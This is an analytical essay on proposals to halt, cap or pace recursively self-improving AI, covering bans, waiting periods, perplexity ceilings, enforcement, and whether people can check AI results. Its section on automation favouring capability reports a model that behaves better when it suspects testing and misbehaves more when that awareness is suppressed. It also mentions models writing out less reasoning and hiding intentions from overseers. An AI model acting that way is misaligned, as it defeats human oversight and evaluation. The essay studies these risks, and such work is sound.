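One argument for stopping early is that people could not keep up with what the programs produce. Suppose a company runs 10,000 AI researchers, each producing 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second. Together they would write about a trillion tokens a day. At 250 words a minute, a thousand full-time human reviewers could read about 100 million words a day. The AI researchers would produce about 10,000 times more than the reviewers could read. If computing power keeps doubling every seven months,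 that ratio would reach about a million within four years.

The assumed speed comes from tests of one openly available model on new chips, and the most capable models may be slower. But even a tenth of that speed would produce 1,000 times too much to read. A better objection is that reviewers don't need to read everything when software such as Lean can check the result. The volume matters most where no independent check exists, and Lermen expects people to rely on other AI systems to summarize the work in those cases. Those systems would have to shorten it ten-thousandfold without leaving out any problems. They might follow the automated researchers' written reasoning (chain of thought), but models don't always reason in writing, and an automated researcher looking for efficiency might adopt designs that write out even less of their reasoning. People also tend to stop checking once the first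 few results turn out well.

The second reason is that automated research would feed on itself. Let C be the research ability of the automated researcher at time t. If its rate of improvement is proportional to its ability, then

dC/dt = kC,

and C grows exponentially. Human researchers, by contrast, don't become cleverer each time they improve a model. Lermen acknowledges that the equation ignores slow experiments, shortages of data and hardware, and the possibility that good ideas become harder to find.

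The equation also can't settle whether there would be an explosion. It describes exponential growth, which has a constant doubling time, and AI already grows exponentially. Lermen cites estimates that computing power doubles every seven months, while better methods halve the computing needed for a given result every eight. Since 1/7 + 1/8 is about 1/3.7, effective computing power doubles about every 3.7 months. Automation could shorten that time once, by raising k. For the doubling time to keep shrinking, which Lermen thinks is possible, the rate of improvement would have to rise faster than ability. If dC/dt = kCᵝ, the doubling time shrinks when β is greater than 1, stays constant when β is 1, as the simple model assumes, and grows when β is less than 1.

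Lermen's third reason, which I think is the most important for evolving programs, is that automation favours capability over safety. An automated researcher needs a score to improve against. Coding and mathematics provide one, but nobody has a comparable score for honesty or willingness to accept correction. A model may also behave better because it recognizes that it is being tested. When Anthropic tested its Mythos Preview model, the model mentioned suspecting a test in about 1% of transcripts, but probes of its internal activity detected signs of that suspicion in 29%. When researchers suppressed those signs, the model misbehaved modestly more often.

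This third reason strengthens the first, because an AI system that summarizes research for people must be trustworthy, and making it so is an unsolved problem in alignment. But Lermen doesn't measure how much automation speeds up each kind of work. Progress on some safety problems can be scored, and he notes that Anthropic has already run automated agents on one of them. Human researchers also find capability easier to measure than alignment, so automation may widen an existing gap. Lermen wants researchers to treat automated AI research as a distinct safety problem, but he does not call for a ban, and someone who accepts all three of his reasons could still prefer strict limits to a halt.

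### Whether precaution forbids itself

Placing the burden of proof on those who proceed is a form of the precautionary principle. The strong version of the principle forbids any activity that might do serious harm until someone shows it is safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that this version forbids everything, including precaution. Withholding a new drug, for example, protects some patients from its side effects, but others may die without it, so the principle rules out both approving the drug and withholding it. It seems to give an answer only when people overlook some of the risks.

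A halt to AI research has risks of its own. It could delay cures, give the lead to a government that ignores it, or leave people without the AI systems that now help to monitor other AI. Under the strong version of the principle, supporters of a halt would have to prove it safe before imposing it, and they can't. This objection applies directly to Bess's demand for complete certainty.

Sunstein didn't give up on precaution, though. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) he defended narrower principles for those two kinds of harm. When harm would be irreversible, he thinks it is worth paying something to keep one's options open while more information comes in. A simple model shows how much. Let p be the chance that going ahead ends in disaster, D the loss if it does, and B the benefit if it doesn't. Suppose that waiting would reveal which of the two is coming, but would reduce the benefit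 to a fraction d of B. Going ahead now is worth (1 − p)B − pD. Waiting is worth d(1 − p)B, because people would then go ahead only if it was safe. Waiting is better when

pD > (1 − d)(1 − p)B.

If the chance of disaster is 5% and waiting gives up a tenth of the benefit, waiting is better when the loss from disaster is more than 1.9 times the benefit. The loss is far below that threshold if only the remaining years of people now alive count, because on Bostrom's figures each person stands to lose 40 years and gain 1,360. It easily passes the threshold if the loss of all later generations counts too. The calculation also depends on people learning something while they wait, so anyone who proposes a halt should say what research would continue during it.

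For catastrophic harm, Sunstein considers maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner drew on John Rawls to set out when this rule is reasonable. People must have no reliable probabilities, they must care relatively little about gains beyond what caution guarantees, and the alternatives to caution must include unacceptable outcomes that are realistic possibilities.

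The case for precaution fits self-improving AI well in some respects. Informed people's estimates of the danger run from well under 1% to near certainty, so nobody has a reliable probability, and almost everyone finds human extinction unacceptable. But a person with a fatal illness cares a great deal about the possible gains, and caution guarantees that person very little. A halt also may not have the better worst case, because a dictatorship could break the ban and build superintelligence first.

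Precaution is therefore more convincing when it forbids less. A ban on all research into better AI would lose many benefits, and Sunstein's objection applies fully to it. A ban only on systems that design their own successors without people would lose much less, since AI could still help find medicines and check software. The narrower principle supports this limited ban much better than a general halt.

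### What each proposal would forbid

At a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing in March 2024, scientists from China and the West agreed that no AI system should copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao signed the statement that includes this ban. The ban also covers AI systems creating new systems of similar or greater ability, but it is narrow enough that people can still use AI in their research.

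The Beijing rule leaves open what counts as approval. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, argue that approving work one doesn't understand is meaningless. They point to Anthropic's report that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development. Under Anthropic's definition, a person supervises this work and approves the results but doesn't have to understand them. A company could therefore comply with the wording of the rule while its staff approved changes they couldn't understand.

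The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, seeks to prohibit a result rather than a method. Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. The institute, a non-profit, had also organized the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments, but its *Anthropic warns of AI self-improvement risks, considers a pause* (2026) acknowledges that the letter "was not heeded".

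These conditions are easier to meet than complete certainty, and the second addresses the lack of consent that Häggström objected to in Bostrom's paper. But the statement doesn't specify who would measure either. It also permits a program to improve itself repeatedly as long as nobody is developing superintelligence, although the people running it may not know where it will end up. The institute's president, Anthony Aguirre, has since criticized the method itself, calling fully autonomous self-improvement probably "the worst idea in the history of humanity" in Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026).

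Yudkowsky and Soares would forbid far more. They want an international treaty that requires large collections of advanced chips to be monitored, and they suggest that the limit for unmonitored chips could be as low as eight of the best from 2024. They set the limit this low because they don't think anyone knows where the danger begins. They would also make it illegal to publish research on more powerful or efficient AI methods. Their proposal is the closest of these to Joy's idea of relinquishing knowledge.

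Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat from Texas, have proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently outlaw two kinds of system. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes the first as a system that outperforms people in most domains or tasks, and the second as one that could work out how to destroy humanity or strip it of power, and then do so. An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that merely "match" people across "a broad range" of tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so, which might have outlawed models already on sale.

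The bill would also pause work on advanced AI, which it defines as systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, probably took about twice that. The Standard, in *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, reports that during the pause nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such systems, or deploy unreleased ones. The pause would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued safety rules. The bill sets no deadline for this, so a government that disliked the department could prolong the pause by not staffing it. After the pause, companies would need federal approval before deploying an advanced system. Some violations could carry up to 20 years in prison.

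The bill's most important provision for evolving programs concerns "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include a system's capacity to modify its own functions. Accounts of its effect differ. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes a ban on systems with these characteristics, whereas Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign to watch for. In the sponsors' announcement, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, Casar says the bill would immediately halt "the capacity for AI to develop new AI instead of humans".

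The provision matters because the threshold of 10²⁵ operations applies only to training. AlphaEvolve improves programs using an already trained model, and the Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites the code around its model without retraining the model, so a limit on training alone could miss both.

The table applies each proposal's wording to three cases. None of the proposals mentions AlphaEvolve, so the entries are interpretations.

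| Proposal | AlphaEvolve searches for a mathematical construction | AlphaEvolve speeds up Gemini's training, and engineers approve the change | A system designs and installs its successor without asking anyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bess | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden if the system is autonomous and has human-level intelligence |
| Beijing statement, 2024 | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | Allowed | Allowed, unless the goal is superintelligence | Forbidden only if it amounts to developing superintelligence |
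| Yudkowsky and Soares | Probably allowed, on monitored chips | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Probably allowed, with a model already released | Forbidden during the pause, then subject to federal rules | Forbidden during the pause, and probably restricted afterwards |

The bill is unlikely to pass the current Republican-controlled Congress, although several employees of leading AI companies have endorsed it, according to the Los Angeles Times's *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). One of them, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe of OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Sanders introduced the bill in the Senate on 23 September 2026 and Casar in the House a day later, and both versions went to committee. Sanders plans to revive it when the new Congress meets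 in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

Some people who share his fears still won't support it. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that the sponsors deserved credit but that "a more measured approach is necessary". On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposed legal limits on its speed instead. Common Dreams reports that Casar responded the same evening: "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control."

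## The case for continuing within limits tied to human understanding

Amodei's main competitor, OpenAI, published its own plan on the same day, 30 November 2026. In it, chief executive Sam Altman and co-founder Greg Brockman share Amodei's view that AI research should go on but needs limits. They would limit how far AI may exceed people, while Amodei would limit how soon a new model may help to build the next one. Both plans are meant to give people time to understand what they have built.

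### A ceiling that rises with understanding

Altman and Brockman think AI should give people more power over their own lives. They see this as a reason to keep building AI, because it already speeds up science and helps find treatments, but also as a reason to limit it. They write that even if researchers align an AI perfectly, something "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control".

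If Altman and Brockman are right, solving alignment would not be enough. A system could pursue exactly the aims its makers intended and still recommend a design for its successor for reasons nobody can follow. People could accept or refuse the advice, but they would have no grounds for either choice, so the system would in practice choose the direction even though people were still formally in charge. Altman and Brockman therefore worry that people would lose the ability to direct AI because they no longer understood it.

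They propose two principles. There should be limits on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people, which can rise as safety techniques improve or as people themselves become more capable. And nobody should pass a capability threshold without demonstrating sufficient safeguards. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had described how this might work eight days earlier, in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Put together, the two documents suggest the following procedure:

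1. Companies agree on a measure of capability and on a first limit.
2. They also agree on what they must be able to do before anyone goes past it. For the first limit, the condition would concern monitorability, because models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable.
3. A company that reaches the limit stops there until it can show that it meets the condition.
4. Companies then set the next limit and the next condition.

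One condition Pachocki suggests for continuing is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. This is less strict than requiring people to understand every result. Research could continue even if no engineer found a chip circuit intuitive, provided that people could follow what the system that designed it was doing. This leaves open whether any monitor could meet the condition for a system much more capable than people.

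The obvious gap is that Altman and Brockman don't give a ceiling, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki set neither a first limit nor a date. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Being Against Handoverism*, Boaz Barak, another OpenAI researcher, also wants a cap on the rate of progress but doesn't know a good way to set one. OpenAI could reply that it can't set an industry-wide limit alone, and that companies had not shared the data they would need to choose one. That is a fair defence of a first draft. But companies can't break a limit that has no number, and if they choose each number as they approach it, they will be under pressure to choose one that lets them continue.

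### Perplexity as the measure

Altman and Brockman call perplexity their closest approximation of a model's IQ and would use it alongside other evaluations. It measures how well a model predicts text. A language model reads one token at a time and gives a probability to every token that might come next. Suppose a text has n tokens, and the model gave probability p₁ to the token that actually came first, p₂ to the one that came second, and so on. Then

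log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)/n,

and perplexity is e raised to that power. Lower is better. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 100% would have a log-perplexity of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

For example, if a model gives the three tokens of a text probabilities of 50%, 25% and 80%, its log-perplexity is (0.69 + 1.39 + 0.22)/3, or about 0.77, and its perplexity is about 2.15. The average uncertainty is the same as in a choice between slightly more than two equally likely tokens. If the second token's probability were 50% instead of 25%, the log-perplexity would be 0.54.

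OpenAI evaluates its models on internal code that they did not see in training. Pachocki published these log-perplexity values. The perplexities are correct only if OpenAI uses natural logarithms, which is the usual convention.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What appeared at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
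| A recent model | 0.76 | 2.14 | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Not yet reached | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | Unknown, but Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" |

Pachocki defends the measure by arguing that a model gets most of its underlying ability from pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict a huge body of text, and that later training mostly draws out abilities it already has. Ordinary benchmarks become useless once models get nearly everything right, whereas OpenAI has tracked perplexity for years. The score would also show faster progress whether people or AI systems had found the improvements. Pachocki thinks AI could produce a rapid series of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, and he doubts that work on alignment and monitoring would keep up.

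He also lists four weaknesses. Companies train and test on different data, so their scores are hard to compare. The score doesn't correspond to any task people care about. It doesn't reflect improvements made outside pretraining, including chain-of-thought reasoning, which made models far more capable without lowering their perplexity. And nobody knows the lowest possible score, because some of what people write is unpredictable.

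A limit is hard to place because we don't know the floor, the lowest possible log-perplexity on OpenAI's code. A model that goes from 0.8 to 0.7 has removed half of its avoidable error if the floor is 0.6, but only a fifth if the floor is 0.3. Pachocki expects that near the floor, ever smaller gains in the score will correspond to larger leaps in intelligence, so a limit that looks only slightly beyond today's models might permit an enormous change.

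A bigger problem is that perplexity doesn't capture gains from later training. Mowshowitz (thezvi) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 came out almost three years after GPT-4 and had about the same perplexity. A cap set in 2023 slightly beyond GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly everything OpenAI achieved until late 2025. The problem is worse for self-evolving programs. AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine don't retrain their models, so either could become far more capable with no change in perplexity. The "other evaluations" would have to catch this, and OpenAI hasn't said what they would be.

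Perplexity also doesn't show how far a model is ahead of people. OpenAI wants a limit relative to human intelligence but gives no human score, so its graph compares models only with one another. Mowshowitz also questions whether better prediction caused the leap in mathematics, since many things about the models were improving at the same time. Pachocki himself says it was not at all clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which score. Researchers may be able to use perplexity to predict that new abilities are coming, but they can't use it to work out which ones to test for.

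### Whether outsiders could check the score

Companies are hard to compare partly because each one divides text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same file equally well, so that the negative logarithms for the whole file add up to 1,000 for both. A model that divides the file into 1,250 tokens has a log-perplexity of 0.8, while one that uses 1,000 longer tokens scores 1.0 and looks much weaker. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggests dividing the total by the number of bytes in the file instead, which is the same for every model.

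Microsoft has also made the first comparison between companies. With OpenAI's permission, it tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's code and reported a log-perplexity of 0.819, close to that of the model underlying GPT-5.6 Sol. The two numbers are comparable because Microsoft uses the same tokens as OpenAI. But Suleyman acknowledges that this is a special case, and each company still measured its own model. Anthropic had published no equivalent figures by the end of November. Mowshowitz thinks legal restrictions following Anthropic's stock-market listing may prevent it from doing so until mid-December.

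A cap would also give companies a reason to make their models look worse than they are, whereas they now benefit when their models look good. A company could do this by submitting a weaker version or choosing test material unlike the model's training data. An outside tester could prevent much of this by running the finished model on a private set of texts. The measure can therefore be checked in principle, but only if companies let someone else do the measuring, and OpenAI's statement doesn't propose a tester.

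### Amodei's five principles

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the danger of AI isn't a fixed probability, like the roll of a die, but depends on how carefully people build it. He rejects a pause because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, because the benefits are large, and because he believes companies can build AI safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it ceased to believe this. He wants legislation with five elements:

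1. Companies assess the risks each time they begin to train a new frontier model or use it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or organizations they license, test the models.
3. Independent evaluators work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
4. A speed limit prevents full recursive self-improvement.
5. The law paces the frontier of AI, so that safety work can keep up with capability.

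The government could also block a model's release, training or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, supports that power but expects bitter arguments over its use. Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that Amodei favours blocking models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security. This is close to OpenAI's second principle, so the largest difference between the two plans is the speed limit.

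Amodei treats recursive self-improvement as a spectrum. It runs from AI making the mathematical operations on a company's chips more efficient, as AlphaEvolve did for Gemini, to a model building its successor, which builds another, "all without any human intervention and understanding". He proposes separating the two with a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which nobody could use a significantly more capable new model to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. A qualified agency could make the wait much longer.

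Enforcing a waiting period only requires knowing when a company finished a model and what it used the model for, whereas applying Ball's distinction between weak and strong recursion requires judging whether people are really in control. If Google finished a new version of Gemini tomorrow, AlphaEvolve could keep using the old version to speed up Gemini's training, but it couldn't use the new one until people had had two or three months to study it.

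Anthropic has adopted a shorter version for itself, as an experiment. After training each model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research on more capable models. Safety work is exempt. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* reports that the company may lengthen the wait over time.

Dwarkesh Patel thinks the 60 days should instead begin only when a company releases the model to the public, as AdamYedidia (2026) explains in *Dwarkesh on public model release*. Users might trick a released model into causing harm, but Patel considers this less dangerous than letting the model help build its successor, so a company that isn't confident enough to release a model should not use it that way. His version would let many more people look for faults before the model influenced later ones. It would also be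 much stricter, because a company that kept a model to itself could never use it to improve the next one.

### How much time a waiting period would buy

In his September essay, Amodei wrote that "even an extra year or two" before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. The waiting period he proposed would probably provide much less time. Gould and Bostock (2026) tested it in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, using the AI Futures Project's model of how AI research speeds up as AI takes over more of the work. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37 days.

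The delay is small because research doesn't stop during the wait. The company goes on working with the best model it may already use, which is only slightly behind the new one. A small change to Lermen's equation for research ability, dC/dt = kC, shows the effect. With a wait of w days, the rate of improvement depends on what ability was w days earlier:

dC/dt = kC(t − w).

For ability to grow by a factor R, this takes longer than it would without a wait, by at most

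w × ln R.

The extra time is close to that maximum when the wait is short compared with the time ability takes to double. If ability has to grow tenfold, ln R is about 2.3, so a 60-day wait adds at most 138 days and a 14-day wait at most 32. These figures are near Gould and Bostock's, although their model is far more detailed and the factor of ten is only an illustration. Because the maximum depends on the logarithm of R, it rises slowly as the required growth increases. If ability had to grow a hundredfold, the maximum delay from a 60-day wait would only double, to 276 days.

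By the same formula, a one-year delay would require a wait of at least 159 days. That is much longer than Amodei's starting figure, but an agency could impose it if Congress let it lengthen the wait "substantially". The AI Futures Project has itself suggested that companies should do AI research only with models they finished training at least nine months earlier.

Lifland ran similar calculations for earlier milestones. A wait of 60 to 90 days delayed the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait delayed them by about two and four weeks, respectively. These figures are medians of wide distributions. They come from the AI Futures Project's own modelling, so their agreement with Gould and Bostock is not independent confirmation.

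Several assumptions affect the answer. Lifland assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which he calls generous. A law that covered only "significantly" better models might shorten the delay by letting a company advance in steps too small to count. But if new models arrived in large, infrequent leaps, the older model would be much further behind and each wait would set the company back more. The calculations also leave out what people learn during the wait. If evaluators used a two-month wait to discover that a model was hiding its intentions, that could matter more than a year's wait without any evaluation.

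### Who decides, who checks, and what follows a breach

Anthropic's 14-day rule currently depends largely on trust. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that the company itself draws the line between capabilities research, which has to wait, and safety research, which is exempt. This is a serious loophole for a self-improving system, because some work, such as building better tools for finding a model's errors, would help with both. Amodei's answer is to embed evaluators who could see what the company's researchers were actually doing. METR has begun this work at Anthropic, but Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says that companies aren't giving evaluators the full access they promised, partly because they want to protect trade secrets. He also thinks a company could easily manipulate its risk reports if it wanted to, and asks what would give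 the tests and audits any force.

A more detailed proposal for enforcing a wait came out before Amodei's essay, from annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*. It works like this:

1. Legislators set a minimum wait, which might begin at 10 days and rise to 90.
2. During training, the company regularly saves a copy of the model. It sends an auditor the copy's hash, a short fingerprint computed from the model's exact numerical weights.
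3. Until the wait is over, the company may use that copy only for safety testing, though it may continue to train it.
4. In an emergency, such as an attack by another AI system, the auditor may release one named copy early to deal with it.

The rule covers any model substantially more capable than the last one to complete its wait, which prevents a company from avoiding the wait through a series of small improvements. A company that wrongly declared a model exempt would face a penalty, though the proposal doesn't specify one. The hash proves that a particular model existed by a given date but not that nobody used it in secret, so the auditor would also need reliable records of which models the company's researchers and agents were running.

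| Proposal | Who sets the limit | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's statement | Society, through shared standards, with no body named | Nobody named | No penalty named |
| Amodei's proposed law | Congress, with an agency able to lengthen the wait | Government agencies, licensed testers and embedded evaluators | The government can block dangerous models, and companies remain liable for harm |
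| Anthropic's 14-day rule | Anthropic | Anthropic, with some outside access | No set penalty, because the rule is voluntary |
| annawang's scheme | Legislators | An auditor who holds the hashes | A penalty still to be decided for misdeclaring a model |

OpenAI's statement is the weakest on all three counts, although OpenAI presents it as a set of principles for shaping standards, not a finished law. Amodei's plan names more of the institutions it would need. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he also wants federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed, and that he opposes letting companies escape liability by showing that they complied. Those positions count against the suspicion that he wants a weak federal law to protect Anthropic from stricter ones.

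### Whether the rules would favour the largest companies

In Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, argues that rules suited to companies with large legal teams let those companies write the rules and keep everyone else out. He adds that Amodei discusses at length how to align AI but not how to align the officials who could shut it down.

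The first complaint is stronger against some parts of the plan than others. Risk assessments, audits and proof of safeguards cost money, and a small company that caught up with the leaders would find them harder to afford. But a waiting period mostly restrains whoever is ahead, because a company whose new model doesn't advance the frontier could use it at once. The rule is in effect a temporary version of Howard's proposal that the laboratory with the best model should not use it for frontier research. Patel's amendment would bring it closer still, because everyone else would get access to the model before its maker could use it to build another.

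The complaint about officials is harder to answer. Amodei wants a defined administrative process so that the government can't block models arbitrarily or in secret. Lifland thinks contested judgments are unavoidable because the science of measuring these risks is so poor, but he would rather have the government make them than companies that profit from going ahead. Neither offers a safeguard against a government that wants the most capable AI for itself.

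### Whether the limits are too weak

Other critics think the proposals barely restrict anything. Before Amodei's second essay, Häggström had compared Amodei to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 50, when the only safe option is to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) now thinks 85 would have been more accurate. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that once recursive self-improvement takes off, reaching the level he fears will take six more generations of Claude. A 14-day wait for each generation adds up to 84 days, and the real delay would probably be shorter because research continues during each wait.

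Amodei describes the 14 days as a "first small step", and the law he proposes would require much more. One company would also find it difficult to wait much longer while its competitors don't. But these points don't justify a wait of only 60 to 90 days, which would apply to every American company and still fall well short of his own "extra year or two".

Lifland thinks even two years would be too short. He expects people to need many years to learn how to align superintelligence with high confidence. Since America's lead over China is much shorter than that, he wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If the negotiations failed, he would have the country resume research as slowly as it could without losing to China. He and Amodei therefore disagree mostly about how much time safety research needs, and less about whether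 waiting periods work.

For limits within one country, Lifland has more faith in capping the computing power that companies may spend on AI research. The cap would apply whichever model did the research, so a company could not avoid it by continuing to use an older model. It would also cover the Darwin Gödel Machine, which a waiting period for new models could miss. But unlike a cap, a waiting period ensures that every new model exists for a while before it influences its successor. How useful that is depends on how quickly people can find a model's faults, and annawang expects that to take longer as models improve, because some faults appear only in long tasks or when many agents work together.

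## Whether people can oversee what they do not understand

A waiting period helps only if people can use it to tell whether something is wrong with the new model. Some people think they usually can, because judging a result takes much less understanding than producing one. Passengers can tell that a plane has landed in the wrong city without knowing how to fly it. On this view, people can oversee programs they don't understand as long as they have good tests, and they can use AI systems they trust to examine the ones they don't. Others think this works only while the gap in capability between a system and its overseers is small. A far more capable system could produce work that passes every test its overseers know how to write, and they would have no way to see what the tests had missed.

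Several of the earlier arguments depend on whether people can oversee what they do not understand. Ball's point that safety work needs AI assumes that people can rely on one AI system to check another, while the case for an early halt assumes that at some stage they can't.

Overseers need some understanding of the system they oversee. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) write that people can intervene only if they understand enough to recognize when to act and have enough control to do it. They warn that an organization creates an illusion of control when it makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it. Overseers can meet this standard for understanding without knowing how a system works inside, as long as they can reliably recognize a bad result.

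### Why checking can be easier than finding

Finding two smaller whole numbers that multiply to 8,051 takes 23 divisions if someone tries the primes in order until they reach 83. Checking the answer takes one multiplication: 83 × 97 = 8,051. The difference grows with the size of the number. Nobody knows how to recover two 300-digit primes from their product on an ordinary computer in a reasonable time, but a laptop can check a proposed answer almost instantly. The person checking doesn't need to know where the factors came from or trust whoever supplied them.

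Formal proofs work in a similar way. Lean, the language that OpenAI used for its Navier–Stokes proof, checks proofs with a small core program. The software company noze explains in *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) that this core treats every proof alike, whoever wrote it, but that people still have to read the formal statement to check that it means what they intended. This can be hard. When Lean subtracts natural numbers, for example, 3 − 5 comes out as 0, because there is no natural number below 0. A mathematician who forgot this could write a valid proof of the wrong theorem. But reading a one-page statement is far less work than following a 200-page proof.

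AlphaEvolve also depends on people being able to check a result without understanding how it was found. It found 593 spheres that touch a central one, and a short program can confirm that none of them overlap.

It is much harder to check that something is absent than that it is present. Anyone who finds a hidden flaw in a program can point to it, but the only comparable evidence that a program has no flaws is a formal proof, which requires an exact definition of every flaw that matters. Unfortunately, the claims people most need to check about a system that designs its successors are claims of absence: that it isn't hiding its intentions and won't turn on people later.

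Checking also gets harder when the result takes years to appear. A change in training might make a model slightly more willing to deceive people, but only in situations that arise two years later, when the model has already helped to build its replacements. For many open-ended goals, such as a good research plan or a fair economic policy, people have no agreed test. They can ask an expert, but if the program is better than the expert, they can't tell which of the two is wrong when they disagree.

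### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Mathematics should be one of the easiest fields in which to oversee a program that outstrips human understanding, because mathematicians agree on what counts as a proof. OpenAI tested this on 6 October 2026 by publishing 722 manuscripts that an unreleased model had largely produced. The manuscripts form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Most results took about as much computing as ChatGPT Pro does in three hours.

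Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results came with a Lean formalization. If each family has one main result, mathematicians could accept about 156 results after reading the formal statements, but someone would have to check the other 216 or so by hand.

Mistakes turned up within a day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two. It also revised 14 more, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI says it found the problems in an internal audit, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts with finding them. Lean would have rejected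 an argument that depended on the wrong sign, so the withdrawn papers presumably had no complete formalization. The 17 papers are 2.4% of the release, but the true share with errors is probably higher because experts had barely started checking the rest.

Mathematicians were making slow progress. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and thought seven were relevant. Only one of those had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be correct or fixable but thought some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. He said that as a journal editor he would have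 thrown it away.

The manuscripts support the optimistic view for the formalized results, since Lean can check a proof however badly the paper is written. But Lean can't check whether the theorem is new or important, so mathematicians still have to judge that. Scientific American describes a result from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model that seemed to be a breakthrough until mathematicians noticed that its key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019.

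The other results show how quickly human review becomes scarce. In May, OpenAI had a single important proof, about distances between points in the plane, and it reported that outside mathematicians had checked the proof and written a companion paper to explain it. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results, all with Lean proofs. By October, neither outside review nor Lean proofs covered every result. The company's own confidence is not a good substitute. In February, its model attempted ten research problems set by experts. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that at least five attempts were probably correct, but that reviewers rejected one that OpenAI had been confident about.

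Experts with enough time may be able to check all of the manuscripts. Some were hard to follow because the model wrote badly, which is an easier problem to fix than a proof too deep for people to grasp. But most AI research has no equivalent of Lean. If mathematicians struggle with 216 unformalized results, engineers will find it harder to judge thousands of proposed changes to how a company trains its models.

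### Experiments with weaker overseers

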